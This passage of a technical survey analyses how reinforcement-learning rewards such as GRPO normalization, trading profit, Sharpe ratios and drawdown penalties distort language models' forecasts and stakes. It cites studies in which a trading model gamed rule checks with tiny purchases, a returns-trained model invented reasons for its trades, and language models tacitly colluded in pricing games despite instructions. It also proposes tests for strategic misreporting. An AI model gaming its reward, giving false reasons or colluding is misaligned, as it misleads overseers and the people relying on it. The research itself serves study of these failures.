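Suppose the true probability is 0.8 and the model's forecasts $r$ already cluster tightly around 0.8. The Brier reward changes with the forecast at a rate of $2(1-r)=0.4$ if the event happens and $2r=1.6$ if it doesn't. The spread of rewards for each outcome is proportional to these rates, so dividing each outcome's probability by its rate gives weights of $0.8/0.4=2$ and $0.2/1.6=0.125$. The effective target is therefore $2/2.125$, or about 0.94, so the model learns to raise its forecasts even though they were already correct.

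The higher forecast then changes the spreads again. For tightly clustered forecasts, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{t'}{1-t'}=\frac{t}{1-t}\times\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the current forecast odds. If both are 4 to 1, the target is 16 to 1. Once the forecast reaches 16 to 1, the target becomes 64 to 1, a probability of 0.985, and the next target is 0.996. It is as if the model counted the same evidence again at each step. The forecast for any event more likely than not drifts towards 1, even if the true probability is only 0.55, and the forecast for any event less likely than not drifts towards 0.

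Changing the scoring rule doesn't help. Under every strictly proper rule described earlier, the two rates of change are $(1-r)w(r)$ and $r\,w(r)$, so the weight $w$ cancels and the log score leads to the same targets as the Brier score. The distortion is absent when the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, because the two standard deviations are then equal, but it appears as the model settles on an answer.

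When the model gives only two answers per question, the division gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the other −1. Training then becomes a winner-take-all forecasting contest between two copies of the model, and such contests create an incentive to exaggerate.

The model also cannot easily recover once it is certain. If every sampled answer is the same, every advantage is zero and learning stops. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), which trained small language models to trade with each other, reports this in two runs, where all the sampled sessions eventually earned identical returns.

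### Simulated questions and gene experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories. Each category had its own true probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. In place of a language model, they used a table of how often to give each forecast from 0.01 to 0.99 in each category, so it could represent the right answers perfectly. The reward was the log score.

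Standard GRPO trained the model to answer 0.99 for every category whose true probability was above one half and 0.01 for every category below. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239, close to the 0.25 that complete overconfidence would produce, since the true probabilities were on average 0.25 away from 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards was removed, the ECE was 0.002.

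They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on the results of real laboratory experiments. For each question, the model gave four estimates of the chance that suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. It was tested on genes that it hadn't seen suppressed in training. The comparison also included the algorithms PPO, which trains a second model to predict the reward, and RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others. Neither divides by the group's standard deviation. The last column measures ranking, as before.

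| Algorithm | ECE | Right side of one half | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 67% | 0.69 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.036 | 68% | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 68% | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.038 | 67% | 0.72 |

A test that counts only correct yes-or-no calls would have missed the problem. Because ranking got worse, recalibrating the forecasts afterwards can't fully repair them. If a model assigns 0.99 to both an event with a 0.6 chance and one with a 0.95 chance, recalibration can't separate them. Standard GRPO was also meant to raise the model's average reward, but that reward began falling on validation questions early in training.

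GRPO usually clips its updates, which limits how much one batch of answers can change the model. In the simulated experiment, even very strict clipping made no difference to calibration, so the researchers ruled it out as a cause of the miscalibration.

Turtel and colleagues had seen similar behaviour in their Polymarket experiment. With the division, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 8% without it. Many were exactly 0 or 1. These figures don't measure calibration, since some events are near-certain, but in one answer the model wrote "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1." That forecast was more extreme than the model's reasoning, which had allowed for a mistake.

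In a market, such a forecaster would look like a reckless contrarian, even without a taste for risk or a reward for opposing the price. Suppose the price and the true probability are both 0.8, so betting has no expected profit. Under the Kelly rule, a model that reports 0.94 would stake 70% of its wealth, and one that reports 0.99 would stake 95%.

### More than two outcomes

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended the analysis to questions with any number of outcomes. If outcome $k$ has true probability $q_k$ and the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma_k$ when it occurs, the effective target for large groups is

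$$q'_k=\frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}.$$

GRPO adds a tiny constant to each standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The target equals the truth only if all the standard deviations are equal.

Ye and colleagues caution that the distortion can sharpen a forecast, flatten it or move probability from one outcome to another, so it isn't always overconfidence. Sharpening is guaranteed if more likely outcomes have smaller spreads, but they don't always. With two outcomes, a model that forecasts around 0.3 for an event with a true probability of 0.8 has an effective target of 0.63, which is less extreme than the truth. The target exceeds 0.8 only when the model's forecasts pass 0.5.

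With three outcomes, training can even favour the least likely one. Suppose candidates A, B and C have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. The model's forecasts are right on average and nearly all give C 20%, but they differ slightly over how to split the rest between A and B. If C wins, the forecasts all score about the same, so dividing by the spread of the scores magnifies their small differences. Under the Brier reward, the formula gives targets of about 33% for A, 13% for B and 53% for C, so training would favour any forecast that happened to give C a little more.

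The researchers tested the division while training GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters. They trained it to search for news, read it and forecast at several dates before an event was decided. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events, and the model gave 16 answers per question. Each row of the table shows one training run's results on later events. The Brier score here sums the squared errors for all outcomes, so it can be as high as 2.

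| Reward | Division | Brier score | Log score | Unusable forecasts, of 3,188 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model had a Brier score of 0.731, and giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771. Training with the division and the log reward therefore made the model's score worse than before training, and slightly worse than that of equal probabilities.

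Part of the gap under the Brier reward comes from unusable forecasts, which received the worst possible score. Leaving them out reduces the gap from 0.09 to roughly 0.04. Under the log reward, both runs had few unusable forecasts, so nearly the whole gap comes from the probabilities themselves. The accuracy of the model's top choice did not differ significantly in either pair. Most of the damage was to calibration, and in these runs it took the form of overconfidence.

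The formula doesn't describe this training exactly, because it assumes that all the answers in a group rest on the same evidence, and here each answer came from its own search. The distortion appeared anyway, which is part of why the experiment is useful.

### Why GRPO divides at all

GRPO became popular for mathematics and programming, where dividing by the spread does little harm. A given answer to a sum is always right or always wrong, so each question has only one possible outcome. The division therefore rescales all answers to a question equally and only changes how much that question counts relative to others. According to *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always or almost never gets right. A forecasting question has at least two possible outcomes, each with its own spread, so the division also changes how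 much each outcome counts within the question.

Ge and Liang (2026) argue for keeping the division in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, proving that under mild conditions it speeds up learning by adapting the step size to each question. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, however, versions with and without it performed about equally well. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. Forecasting rewards are usually noisy and close together.

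Removing the division can hurt training when a reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. The model got the format right 76% of the time with the division and never without it. A forecasting reward with added penalties for unreadable answers could have the same problem, though the AlphaBet runs without the division produced few unusable forecasts.

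For forecasts, there is a strong case for dropping the division by each question's standard deviation. Turtel and colleagues dropped it when comparing five scoring rules, to keep the training signal tied to the score, and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) did the same. A designer who wants steadier steps can instead divide by the standard deviation over a large batch of questions, as *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* does. One question's outcome hardly affects the batch's standard deviation, so the two possible outcomes keep their proper weights.

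### Dividing a profit

The same formula implies that the division would also distort a reward for trading profit, but this is an inference and not an experimental result.

Suppose a contract costs 80 cents, the true probability is 0.7, and half of the model's answers buy one contract while the rest do nothing. Buying loses 10 cents on average. If the event happens, the buyers gain 20 cents and get an advantage of +1. If it doesn't, they lose 80 cents and get an advantage of −1. The division makes the two advantages equal in size, even though the loss is four times the gain. Buying therefore has an average advantage of $0.7-0.3=+0.4$, so training makes the model more likely to buy even though buying loses money on average.

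At a price of 10 cents and a true probability of 0.2, buying makes 10 cents on average but has an average advantage of −0.6. The price has no effect on the comparison, so the model learns to bet on whichever outcome is likelier, and it would win often but lose money. An observer might conclude that training on profit made the agent prefer favourites, when in fact the optimizer had prevented it from learning about profit.

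### When answers compete with each other

Subtracting the mean is harmless only if one answer can't affect the rewards of the others. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out what happens when it can, for instance when a designer rewards answers for being different from one another. An answer that raises the others' rewards also raises the mean, which counts against it. With $K$ answers, the effective payoff of answer $k$ is

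$$r_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}r_j,$$

its own reward minus the average of the others'. These payoffs always add up to zero, so the answers play a zero-sum tournament. An answer does well by lowering the others' rewards, even at some cost to itself. An action that costs it $1 pays off if it costs the others more than $1 each on average.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult of a given country, so that its answers would match the distribution of opinion there. Each answer's reward was twice the share of people who gave it, minus the share of the other sampled answers that matched it. Suppose 60% of people say yes, and the model answers twice. If one answer is yes and the other no, yes earns 1.2 and no earns 0.8, so training favours yes. If the answers match, they earn the same reward and training changes nothing. The penalty for matching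 always applies equally to both answers, so it cancels out, and training only pushes the model towards the majority answer.

The model did collapse onto the majority answer. Its squared distance from public opinion rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49, and on 97% of the test questions at least nine tenths of its answers were identical. With four or eight answers per question, the distance was 0.18. The researchers' remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward. It reduced the distance to 0.08 with two answers per question. The researchers had already left out division by the standard deviation in these experiments, and restoring it did not help.

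Ordinary forecasting rewards escape the tournament. A Brier or log score depends only on the model's own forecast and the outcome, so one sampled forecast can't change another's reward. Profit and log wealth at a fixed historical price escape it for the same reason, because none of the sampled trades moves the price. (They are still vulnerable to the division.)

The optimizer can also undo a reward for the group's combined forecast. If every answer receives the score of the group's average forecast, every reward equals the mean, so all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Team-GRPO would instead credit each forecast with its effect on the combined forecast's score, which is the rule suggested earlier for rewarding independent information.

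### If the sampled agents shared a market

A designer might let the sampled agents trade with one another instead of at historical prices. The analysis below is an inference from the theorem, which Gao and colleagues did not test on markets.

If the agents trade only among themselves, without fees or a subsidy, their profits already add up to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. The tournament matters if they can also take money from outsiders.

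Suppose two agents both correctly believe an event has probability 0.6. They place orders at the same time and pay the same price, which starts at 50 cents and rises by 0.1 cent for each contract ordered. An agent alone in this market would make the most money by buying 50 contracts, which moves the price to 55 cents. Two agents that each maximize their own profit would buy about 33 each, move the price to about 57 cents and make $1.11 apiece.

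Under GRPO, each agent would be trained to earn more than the other. They would buy 50 each, the price would reach 60 cents and neither would make any money. If one agent cut its order to 49, the price would fall to 59.9 cents and that agent would earn 4.9 cents, but its rival would earn 5 cents. The same calculation gives a price of 60 cents for any number of agents.

Economists have seen this in simulations of competing firms. *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games* (2009) describes earlier programs that selected firms' output levels by profit and ended at the competitive outcome rather than the one where each firm maximizes its own profit.

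In this example the tournament would make the price match what the agents believe. It wouldn't push them to go against the market more than their evidence supports. But each agent would hold a risky position with no expected gain, which an observer could easily mistake for variance-seeking.

The remedy is to compare each agent with agents in other markets. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* runs several parallel copies of each trading session with the same underlying values and random noise. It subtracts the average return at the same point across the copies from each agent's return, so an agent can't improve its advantage by hurting the agents it trades with.

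## Training experiments: agents rewarded for trading profit

Most language models trained to trade choose what to buy or sell without ever stating a probability, and their reward depends on how their account performs. Researchers have based this reward on profit, log return, the Sharpe ratio and penalties for losses. The same belief would lead an agent to stake a different amount under each.

### What each reward asks for

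The running example can be treated as one bet repeated many times, with a correct belief of 0.6 and a price of 0.5. An agent that stakes a fraction $f$ of its wealth gains $f$ in 60% of bets and loses $f$ in the rest. Its return averages $0.2f$, with a standard deviation of $0.98f$.

The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Drawdown is how far an account has fallen from its previous peak, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the drawdown penalty. The table assumes an interest rate of zero and an account currently at its peak.

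| Reward | Value for a stake of $f$ | Best stake |
|---|---|---|
| Profit or return | $0.2f$ | 100% |
| Log return | $0.6\ln(1+f)+0.4\ln(1-f)$ | 20% |
| Sharpe ratio | $0.2f/0.98f=0.204$ | any |
| Return minus $\lambda$ × drawdown | $0.2f-0.4\lambda f$ | 100% if $\lambda<0.5$, nothing if $\lambda>0.5$ |
| Return minus $\lambda$ × squared drawdown | $0.2f-0.4\lambda f^2$ | 25% divided by $\lambda$, up to 100% |

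Doubling the stake doubles both the average return and its spread, so the Sharpe ratio stays the same. Rewarding an agent on this ratio therefore favours good bets over bad ones but gives it no reason to prefer one stake size over another. But if idle cash earns nothing and the formula still subtracts an interest rate, the ratio rises with the stake, and the agent scores highest by betting everything.

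A penalty proportional to the drawdown leads the agent to stake either everything or nothing. Squaring the drawdown gives a moderate stake, which happens to match the Kelly stake here when $\lambda=1.25$. At a belief of 0.9, though, the same squared penalty would have the agent stake everything, while the Kelly stake is 80%. If the penalty is instead on the maximum drawdown, the worst fall so far, then once an account has fallen by 30% and recovered, a new fall adds no penalty until it exceeds 30%.

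### The differential Sharpe ratio

A Sharpe ratio describes a whole trading record, but an agent learns faster from a reward after each trade. John Moody, Matthew Saffell and colleagues proposed a solution in the late 1990s, the differential Sharpe ratio. It keeps a running average $A$ of returns and a running average $B$ of squared returns, so the Sharpe ratio to date is $A/\sqrt{B-A^2}$. The reward for a new return $R$ is the rate at which that return changes the ratio:

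$$D=\frac{B(R-A)-\tfrac12A(R^2-B)}{(B-A^2)^{3/2}}.$$

In the running example, $R$ averages $0.2f$ and $R^2$ is always $f^2$. The part of the expected reward that depends on the stake is therefore proportional to $0.2Bf-\tfrac12Af^2$. If $A$ is positive, this is highest at

$$f=\frac{0.2B}{A},$$

up to a limit of 100%.

Suppose the agent's belief and the price stay fixed, and the agent has been staking 20% of its wealth, so $B$ is 0.04. If its average return $A$ has been 0.04, as it should expect, the best next stake is again 20%. If a lucky run has raised $A$ to 0.08, the best stake is 10%. If an unlucky run has lowered $A$ to 0.02, the best stake is 40%, and if $A$ is zero or negative, the best stake is everything it has.

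A losing agent has a negative Sharpe ratio, and larger swings in its returns bring that ratio closer to zero. An agent rewarded for its Sharpe ratio might therefore learn to bet more after losses if it can see its own record. An observer could mistake this for a liking for risk or growing confidence, when the agent was only following its reward.

### When wealth compounds

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani et al., 2026) discusses whether trained agents fall into the trap described earlier, in which maximizing expected wealth leads almost certainly to ruin. In the paper's example, an agent starts with $100 and chooses what fraction of its wealth to invest before each toss of a fair coin. The invested amount grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails.

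Each toss earns 5% of the investment on average. An agent that always invests everything has an expected wealth of about $13,150 after 100 tosses. But one head and one tail multiply its wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so with 50 of each it ends with 52 cents. Log wealth grows fastest when the agent invests 25% each time, which would leave it with $186 after the same tosses. Investing more than 50% every time makes wealth shrink in the long run.

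*Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) tested PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on this game, where the best stake can be worked out in two lines of algebra. The trained agents took less risk than one that always invests everything, but they still ended up with less than they started with.

Baumann and colleagues describe three remedies:

- The first transforms wealth before computing the reward, using a function estimated from the data. In this game the logarithm does the job, and a designer who knows that wealth compounds can simply use it, as KellyBench does.
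- The second adds an estimate of the long-run growth rate to the usual objective. *Beyond expected value* (2025) estimates this rate from the rewards observed along a single run.
- The third leaves the reward alone and has the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode.

All three methods produced better strategies in the coin game. The third probably works because training rarely includes the few enormous wins that dominate the average. Investing everything still maximises the exact expected wealth, so an agent trained on enough episodes could in principle become reckless again. Researchers have tried these methods only in simple environments, such as a simulated lunar lander, not on language models that trade.

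### FLAG-Trader

In *FLAG-TRADER*, Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train a very small language model, with 135 million parameters, to trade one asset at a time. Each day the model received recent prices, the state of its account and its last ten rewards. It could spend all its cash on the asset, sell everything or do nothing. The reward was the daily change in the Sharpe ratio of its whole trading record, which is similar to Moody and Saffell's measure.

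The stock tests ran from October 2020 to early May 2021, and the Bitcoin test from April to November 2023. The table compares the agent with someone who bought the asset at the start and kept it.

| Asset | Agent's return | Buy-and-hold return | Agent's maximum drawdown | Buy-and-hold maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.1% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Johnson & Johnson | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.3% | 9.8% |
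| UVV | 46.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 15.4% |
| Honeywell | 34.3% | 33.3% | 10.9% | 9.2% |
| Tesla | 50.4% | 39.2% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Bitcoin | 45.5% | 21.8% | 24.4% | 20.8% |

The agent earned more in every case, but every asset's price also rose, so any agent that bought early and stayed invested would have made a profit. The trained agent's maximum drawdown was smaller than buy-and-hold's only for Johnson & Johnson. For UVV, its Sharpe ratio, which training rewarded, was lower than buy-and-hold's (1.46 against 2.11).

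For UVV, Xiong and colleagues report annual volatility of 68% for the agent and 29% for the share. An agent that is either fully invested or entirely in cash can't be much more volatile than the share it trades, so the 68% figure is hard to reconcile with the stated rules.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the other language models were larger and the results don't include the small model before training. They also omit turnover, the amount of trading. An agent that paid 0.1% of its wealth in trading costs every day would lose about 14% over 150 trading days, nearly as much as Microsoft shares gained.

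FLAG-Trader can't show whether a Sharpe reward makes an agent bet too much, because its agent couldn't choose how much to stake. The agent also didn't state a probability. The model computes a probability of choosing "buy", but this describes how it will act, and it could be 0.99 even if the model estimated only a slight advantage in buying.

### A reward with rules about size

In the University of Washington master's thesis *Towards Smarter Trading*, Li (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with GRPO on prices, news and company accounts for five American stocks. The models chose how many shares to buy or sell. Each answer also had to include a target price and a stop-loss, a lower price at which to sell.

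The main reward, 60% of the total, compared the account's value after five trading days with what it would have been without the new trade. Li passed the difference $x$, as a fraction of the account, through an S-shaped curve, $\tanh(x/0.02)$, so that one exceptional week could not dominate training. The rest of the reward depended on following trading rules, citing real data and producing a valid answer.

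The S-shaped curve can reward trades that lose money on average, because once a loss exceeds a few percent, making it larger hardly lowers the reward further. For example, a trade with a 60% chance of raising the account by 2% and a 40% chance of lowering it by 10% loses 2.8% on average, but its expected reward is $0.6\times0.76-0.4\times1.00$, or about +0.06. The effect is small if each trade uses only a tenth of the account, but it could matter for an agent that always invests everything.

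In early runs the model exploited another weakness by making all its purchases tiny, which passed every check and earned a small positive reward for obeying the rules. Li then added penalties for tiny purchases and bonuses for larger trades, with the highest rule bonus for purchases of 5–15% of the account. In a later sale of JPMorgan shares, the model calculated 10% of the account as a target in its written reasoning, although the 5–15% range applied to purchases. The model's trade sizes therefore reflect these rules as well as any belief or attitude to risk.

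The test covered 101 trading days from November 2025 to March 2026, after the release of both base models, so neither model could have memorized the prices. Two of the five stocks fell by about 8%, one barely moved, and two rose by 14% and 17%. Li also retrained Llama to buy with all its cash or sell all its shares. A decision that broke the rules, such as trying to spend more cash than the agent had, counted as doing nothing.

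| Agent | Return | Maximum drawdown | Valid decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 1.22% | 10.2% | 31% |
| Llama after training | 1.96% | 9.2% | 31% |
| Llama trained to trade all or nothing | 3.17% | 12.2% | 73% |
| Qwen before training | 0.52% | 5.7% | 71% |
| Qwen after training | 0.90% | 2.6% | 99% |
| Buy and hold | 3.14% | 13.1% | – |

Training raised both models' returns, but by less than one percentage point. Li describes a 0.63-point difference in a related comparison as about the size of the variation between runs, so the gains may be partly luck. The trained models that chose their own stakes had smaller drawdowns than buy-and-hold but earned less. The version that could not choose its stakes had nearly the same return and drawdown as buy-and-hold.

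Trained Qwen earned 0.90% over the test, but its Sharpe ratio was −0.70 because the formula subtracts an interest rate of about 3% a year, or 1.2% over the test. Idle cash is a simpler explanation for Qwen's result than the difficult market that Li blames for the weak Sharpe ratios. Training on this ratio would have pushed such a cautious agent towards larger stakes.

The thesis reports neither turnover nor forecast confidence. Li's GRPO also divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which can make a model favour frequent wins over profitable ones, as argued in the previous section.

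### Returns and reasons

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined in *Trade-R1* whether a model rewarded for returns still gives honest reasons. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to choose Chinese shares from daily news. They rewarded one version only for excess return, the amount by which its portfolio beat a market index over the next ten days. That version earned 37.62% in a test from July to October 2025, when Chinese shares were rising.

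Sun and colleagues still count this version as a failure. They argue that a model trained on returns alone memorizes which shares did well during training, then generates made-up reasons for buying them. Such a model would follow recent winners, which is hardly contrarian in the usual sense, although anyone who expects a share to beat the market thinks it is underpriced. The model's stated reasons can therefore differ from the actual cause of a trade even when the trade makes money.

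Their remedy uses a second language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the evidence, the reasoning and the chosen shares agree. For a score of $s$, the reward multiplies gains by $0.5+s$ and losses by $2-s$. This produced the most consistent reasoning and carried over better to American shares.

The formula also changes the incentive to take risks, although this follows from the algebra and the experiment didn't test it. With a perfect score, gains are multiplied by 1.5 and losses by 1, so an even chance of gaining or losing 10% has an expected reward of +2.5 points, although its expected return is zero. At a score of 0.5, the same gamble has an expected reward of −2.5 points. The expected reward is positive when the score is above 0.75, so a model that writes convincing explanations has a reason to gamble.

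We can't tell from the experiment whether it did. A formula weighted the chosen shares by company size, so the model didn't decide how much to invest in each one. It also gave no probabilities.

### How much the trading records can show

Most tests in this field are short. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies, including FLAG-Trader. Of the ten that used real market prices and gave complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. Only four of the 18 met the minimum standard for showing results from different kinds of market. None fully accounted for trading costs or for what the model might have memorized about the test period. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue that short periods and small selections of stocks make these agents look better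 than they are.

Costs can change a result considerably. Xu and colleagues cite a one-year reproduction of the TradingAgents system in which the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once costs were included.

Selection can also make agents appear to seek risk. Xu and colleagues point out that the developers of FinMem, another trading agent, chose the risk setting that earned the highest return during the test itself. In a rising market, this tends to favour the riskiest setting, even if no agent has learned anything.

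These studies show that a trading reward can change what a language model does. They are weak evidence that it makes the model a better investor, and they contain almost no evidence about the model's beliefs.

### More accurate and poorer

In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) rewarded a model for correct predictions instead of profit. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, daily Bitcoin prices, volumes and technical indicators, and trained it to classify the next day's market as rising, falling or roughly flat. They trained it first on labelled examples and then with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for the right class and 0 for a wrong one.

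*Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that training made the model's classifications more accurate. But when a fixed rule turned the classifications into simulated trades, the trained model earned less than the original, and the most accurate version lost 14.8%.

The classification reward is the same for every correct answer, whatever the size of the price movement. Suppose one trader is right on 60% of days, gaining 1% each time, and loses 2% on the others. That trader loses 0.2% a day on average, but earns a higher reward than a trader who is right on only 45% of days, gaining 2% each time and losing 1% on the others, and who makes 0.35% a day on average.

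It also discards uncertainty. If the chances are 50% for a flat day, 40% for a fall and 10% for a rise, the model's best answer is "flat". A trader who held Bitcoin on that advice would ignore the large risk of a fall.

Jang and colleagues call the result both reward hacking and "objective mismatch". The second term fits better, since the model did what it was rewarded for. Although the experiment is sometimes relevant to arguments against training on forecasts, it doesn't count against proper scoring rules. Rewarding a model for the right class encourages it to name the most likely one but gives it no reason to state an honest probability. Even perfect probabilities for the three classes would leave out how far the price might move.

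A yes-or-no contract avoids that second problem because its price fixes both the possible gain and the possible loss. A trader can calculate the expected profit from the true probability and the price alone. Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the Brier score, with no reward for profit, and it made an estimated return of over 10% in simulated Polymarket bets.

Profit still depends heavily on the size of the stakes. Wang and colleagues applied five trading rules to the same archive of one agent's Polymarket forecasts. Betting the same amount on every apparent edge lost 10.7% of the money staked. Betting in proportion to the edge lost 55.5%, because the largest bets were on confident mistakes. A rule that filtered out risky trades and then bet a quarter of the Kelly stake gained 15.9%.

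The archive had a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 that comes from always forecasting 0.5. With only 42 trades, the gain could easily be luck, but the comparison shows a problem with training on profit. The same poor forecasts would have received a large penalty under one staking rule and a positive reward under another.

### Learning to hold back

Several agents that learn from profit in the same market may learn to earn more by trading less. In the previous section's example, two agents' orders push up a shared price. If each agent maximizes its own profit, both buy about 33 contracts and each has an expected profit of $1.11. If both stop at 25, the price reaches only 55 cents and each agent's expected profit is $1.25.

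The restraint is unstable in a single round, because if one agent buys 25, the other can expect to make $1.41 by buying 37 or 38. When they meet repeatedly, however, each can respond to a large order with large orders of its own, and that threat may keep both at 25. Their stakes and the market price would then understate their beliefs, even though neither agent dislikes risk.

Experiments on product pricing suggest that agents can learn such behaviour. Chen, Peng and colleagues cite Calvano and colleagues (2020), who found that simple learning algorithms in a repeated market consistently learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. They also cite Riemer and colleagues (2026), who found that language models with written reasoning colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed not to. Other research they describe finds that the rules of an auction or platform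 affect whether algorithms collude.

Sellers can coordinate prices more easily than traders can coordinate trades on a forecast. A seller can usually see a rival's price cut, but a trader may not know whether a price moved because a rival stopped cooperating or because someone else had news. The pricing results therefore make it plausible that agents would learn to withhold information in prediction markets, but don't show that they do.

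The choice of optimizer also affects collusion. When GRPO compares agents in the same market, it rewards each one for outperforming the others, which discourages collusion. Comparing agents across parallel markets leaves collusion profitable. An agent trained on a proper score for its own forecast gains nothing from a rival's restraint.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained one copy of a model on trading profit and another on a proper score, then compared their beliefs. The closest is the five-way comparison by Turtel and colleagues, which kept the model and questions fixed and changed only the scoring rule, but none of the five rewards was profit. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), calls for experiments with matched data, models and computing budgets. It proposes comparing proper-score training with a separate tool that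 recalibrates a model's forecasts, but that comparison would not test the effect of training on profit.

A direct test would start with several copies of one model and thousands of resolved yes-or-no questions. Every copy would see the same evidence and the same market price from before the outcome, and each condition would need several runs. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation would have to go, since it could make even the Brier-trained copies overconfident. The rewards would be:

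- the Brier score of a stated probability;
- the change in log wealth when the environment places the full Kelly stake;
- the profit on one contract;
- the profit when the environment makes the stake proportional to the disagreement with the price;
- the profit when the model states a probability and separately chooses its own stake, up to a limit.

In theory, the first two rewards should produce honest reports. The third should teach the model which side of the price to be on, but not how far from it. The fourth should push reports towards 0 and 1. Under the last, stakes should rise to the limit, and nothing in the reward would keep the stated probability accurate.

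The researchers would also ask every copy for probabilities on new questions with no bet attached, using the same neutral instructions, to help tell whether training had changed the copies' beliefs or only their reports. If the profit-trained copies exaggerated only when trading, that would suggest strategic misreporting. If they exaggerated in both settings, training might have changed their beliefs or created a habit of exaggerating that carried over. Asking for the same forecast in other ways, such as the probability that the event won't happen, would help distinguish these two explanations.

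Showing a model the same evidence with different prices would test for contrarianism. An honest forecaster may move towards a price because the price carries information, but it has no general reason to move away. The outcomes would then show whether each copy's disagreements with the price were justified, though as with the Alpha Score, this could take hundreds of questions. Comparing the copies' reports is much easier, because their answers to the same question can differ visibly before anyone knows the outcome.

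## Tests of risk attitude: telling appetite for risk from overconfidence

If an agent stakes more after training on trading profit, we can't tell from the stakes alone whether it has become more willing to take risks or has started to overestimate its edge.

Suppose an agent stakes 20% of its wealth on a contract priced at 0.5. A full Kelly bettor does this if it believes the probability is 0.6. A half-Kelly bettor does it if it believes 0.7, because the full Kelly stake for that belief is 40%. Many other combinations fit too. For an agent with constant relative risk aversion $\eta$, a stake $f$ at this price implies a belief $p$ with

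$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{1+f}{1-f}\right)^{\eta}.$$

With a 20% stake, the expression in brackets is 1.5, so the agent's belief could be 0.55 ($\eta=\tfrac12$), 0.60 ($\eta=1$), 0.69 ($\eta=2$) or 0.77 ($\eta=3$).

If 60% of the events happen, only the full Kelly bettor is calibrated, but both bettors end up equally rich. The difference matters when a designer tries to improve the half-Kelly bettor. Correcting only its forecasts would cut its stake to 10%, half the ideal. If the designer removed only its caution, the stake would rise to 40%, and its wealth would slowly shrink.

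### Separating the two

The simplest test is a lottery with stated odds. An evaluator tells the agent that a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1 with exactly 60% probability, then asks how much of its $100 it would stake. A full Kelly bettor would stake $20 and a half-Kelly bettor $10. If the agent accepts the stated odds, overconfidence in its own forecasts can't affect its answer.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that conversational models' choices depend on the order of the options and on whether the question describes gains or losses. These models also choose differently when they have to infer the odds from past outcomes, as a trader does, than when they are told the odds. Reasoning models were much more consistent, apparently because of their training in mathematics. A lottery test is therefore a better guide to how a reasoning model would trade than to how a conversational model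 would.

Another measure is the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a gamble. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. An agent that would swap it for $38 is risk-averse, and one that would refuse $55 is risk-seeking. An evaluator can ask for this amount directly or offer the gamble against a series of sure amounts and see where the agent switches. Asking directly is quicker, but the agent might not choose in line with its answer. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models by Aligning Behavioral and Neural Representations*, asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, for the most it would pay to play each of many gambles. They also had it make 3,000 choices between pairs of gambles, which gave a much more detailed picture of its preferences.

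An evaluator can also keep the real question and vary the price. A risk-averse agent stops buying when the price reaches its estimated probability, however cautious it is. At a price of 0.6, the full Kelly bettor buys nothing, while the half-Kelly bettor still stakes 12.5%. This test doesn't distinguish caution from deference to the market, since betting a fraction of Kelly is the same as moving one's belief towards the price.

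Finally, the evaluator can ask for a probability separately from the bet and reward it using a proper scoring rule. If the rewards from the score and the bet are added together, a risk-averse agent that has bet on yes may understate its probability of yes, so that a better score offsets some of the loss if the answer is no. Rewarding only one of the two, chosen at random, removes this reason to hedge.

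### Belief-to-decision curves

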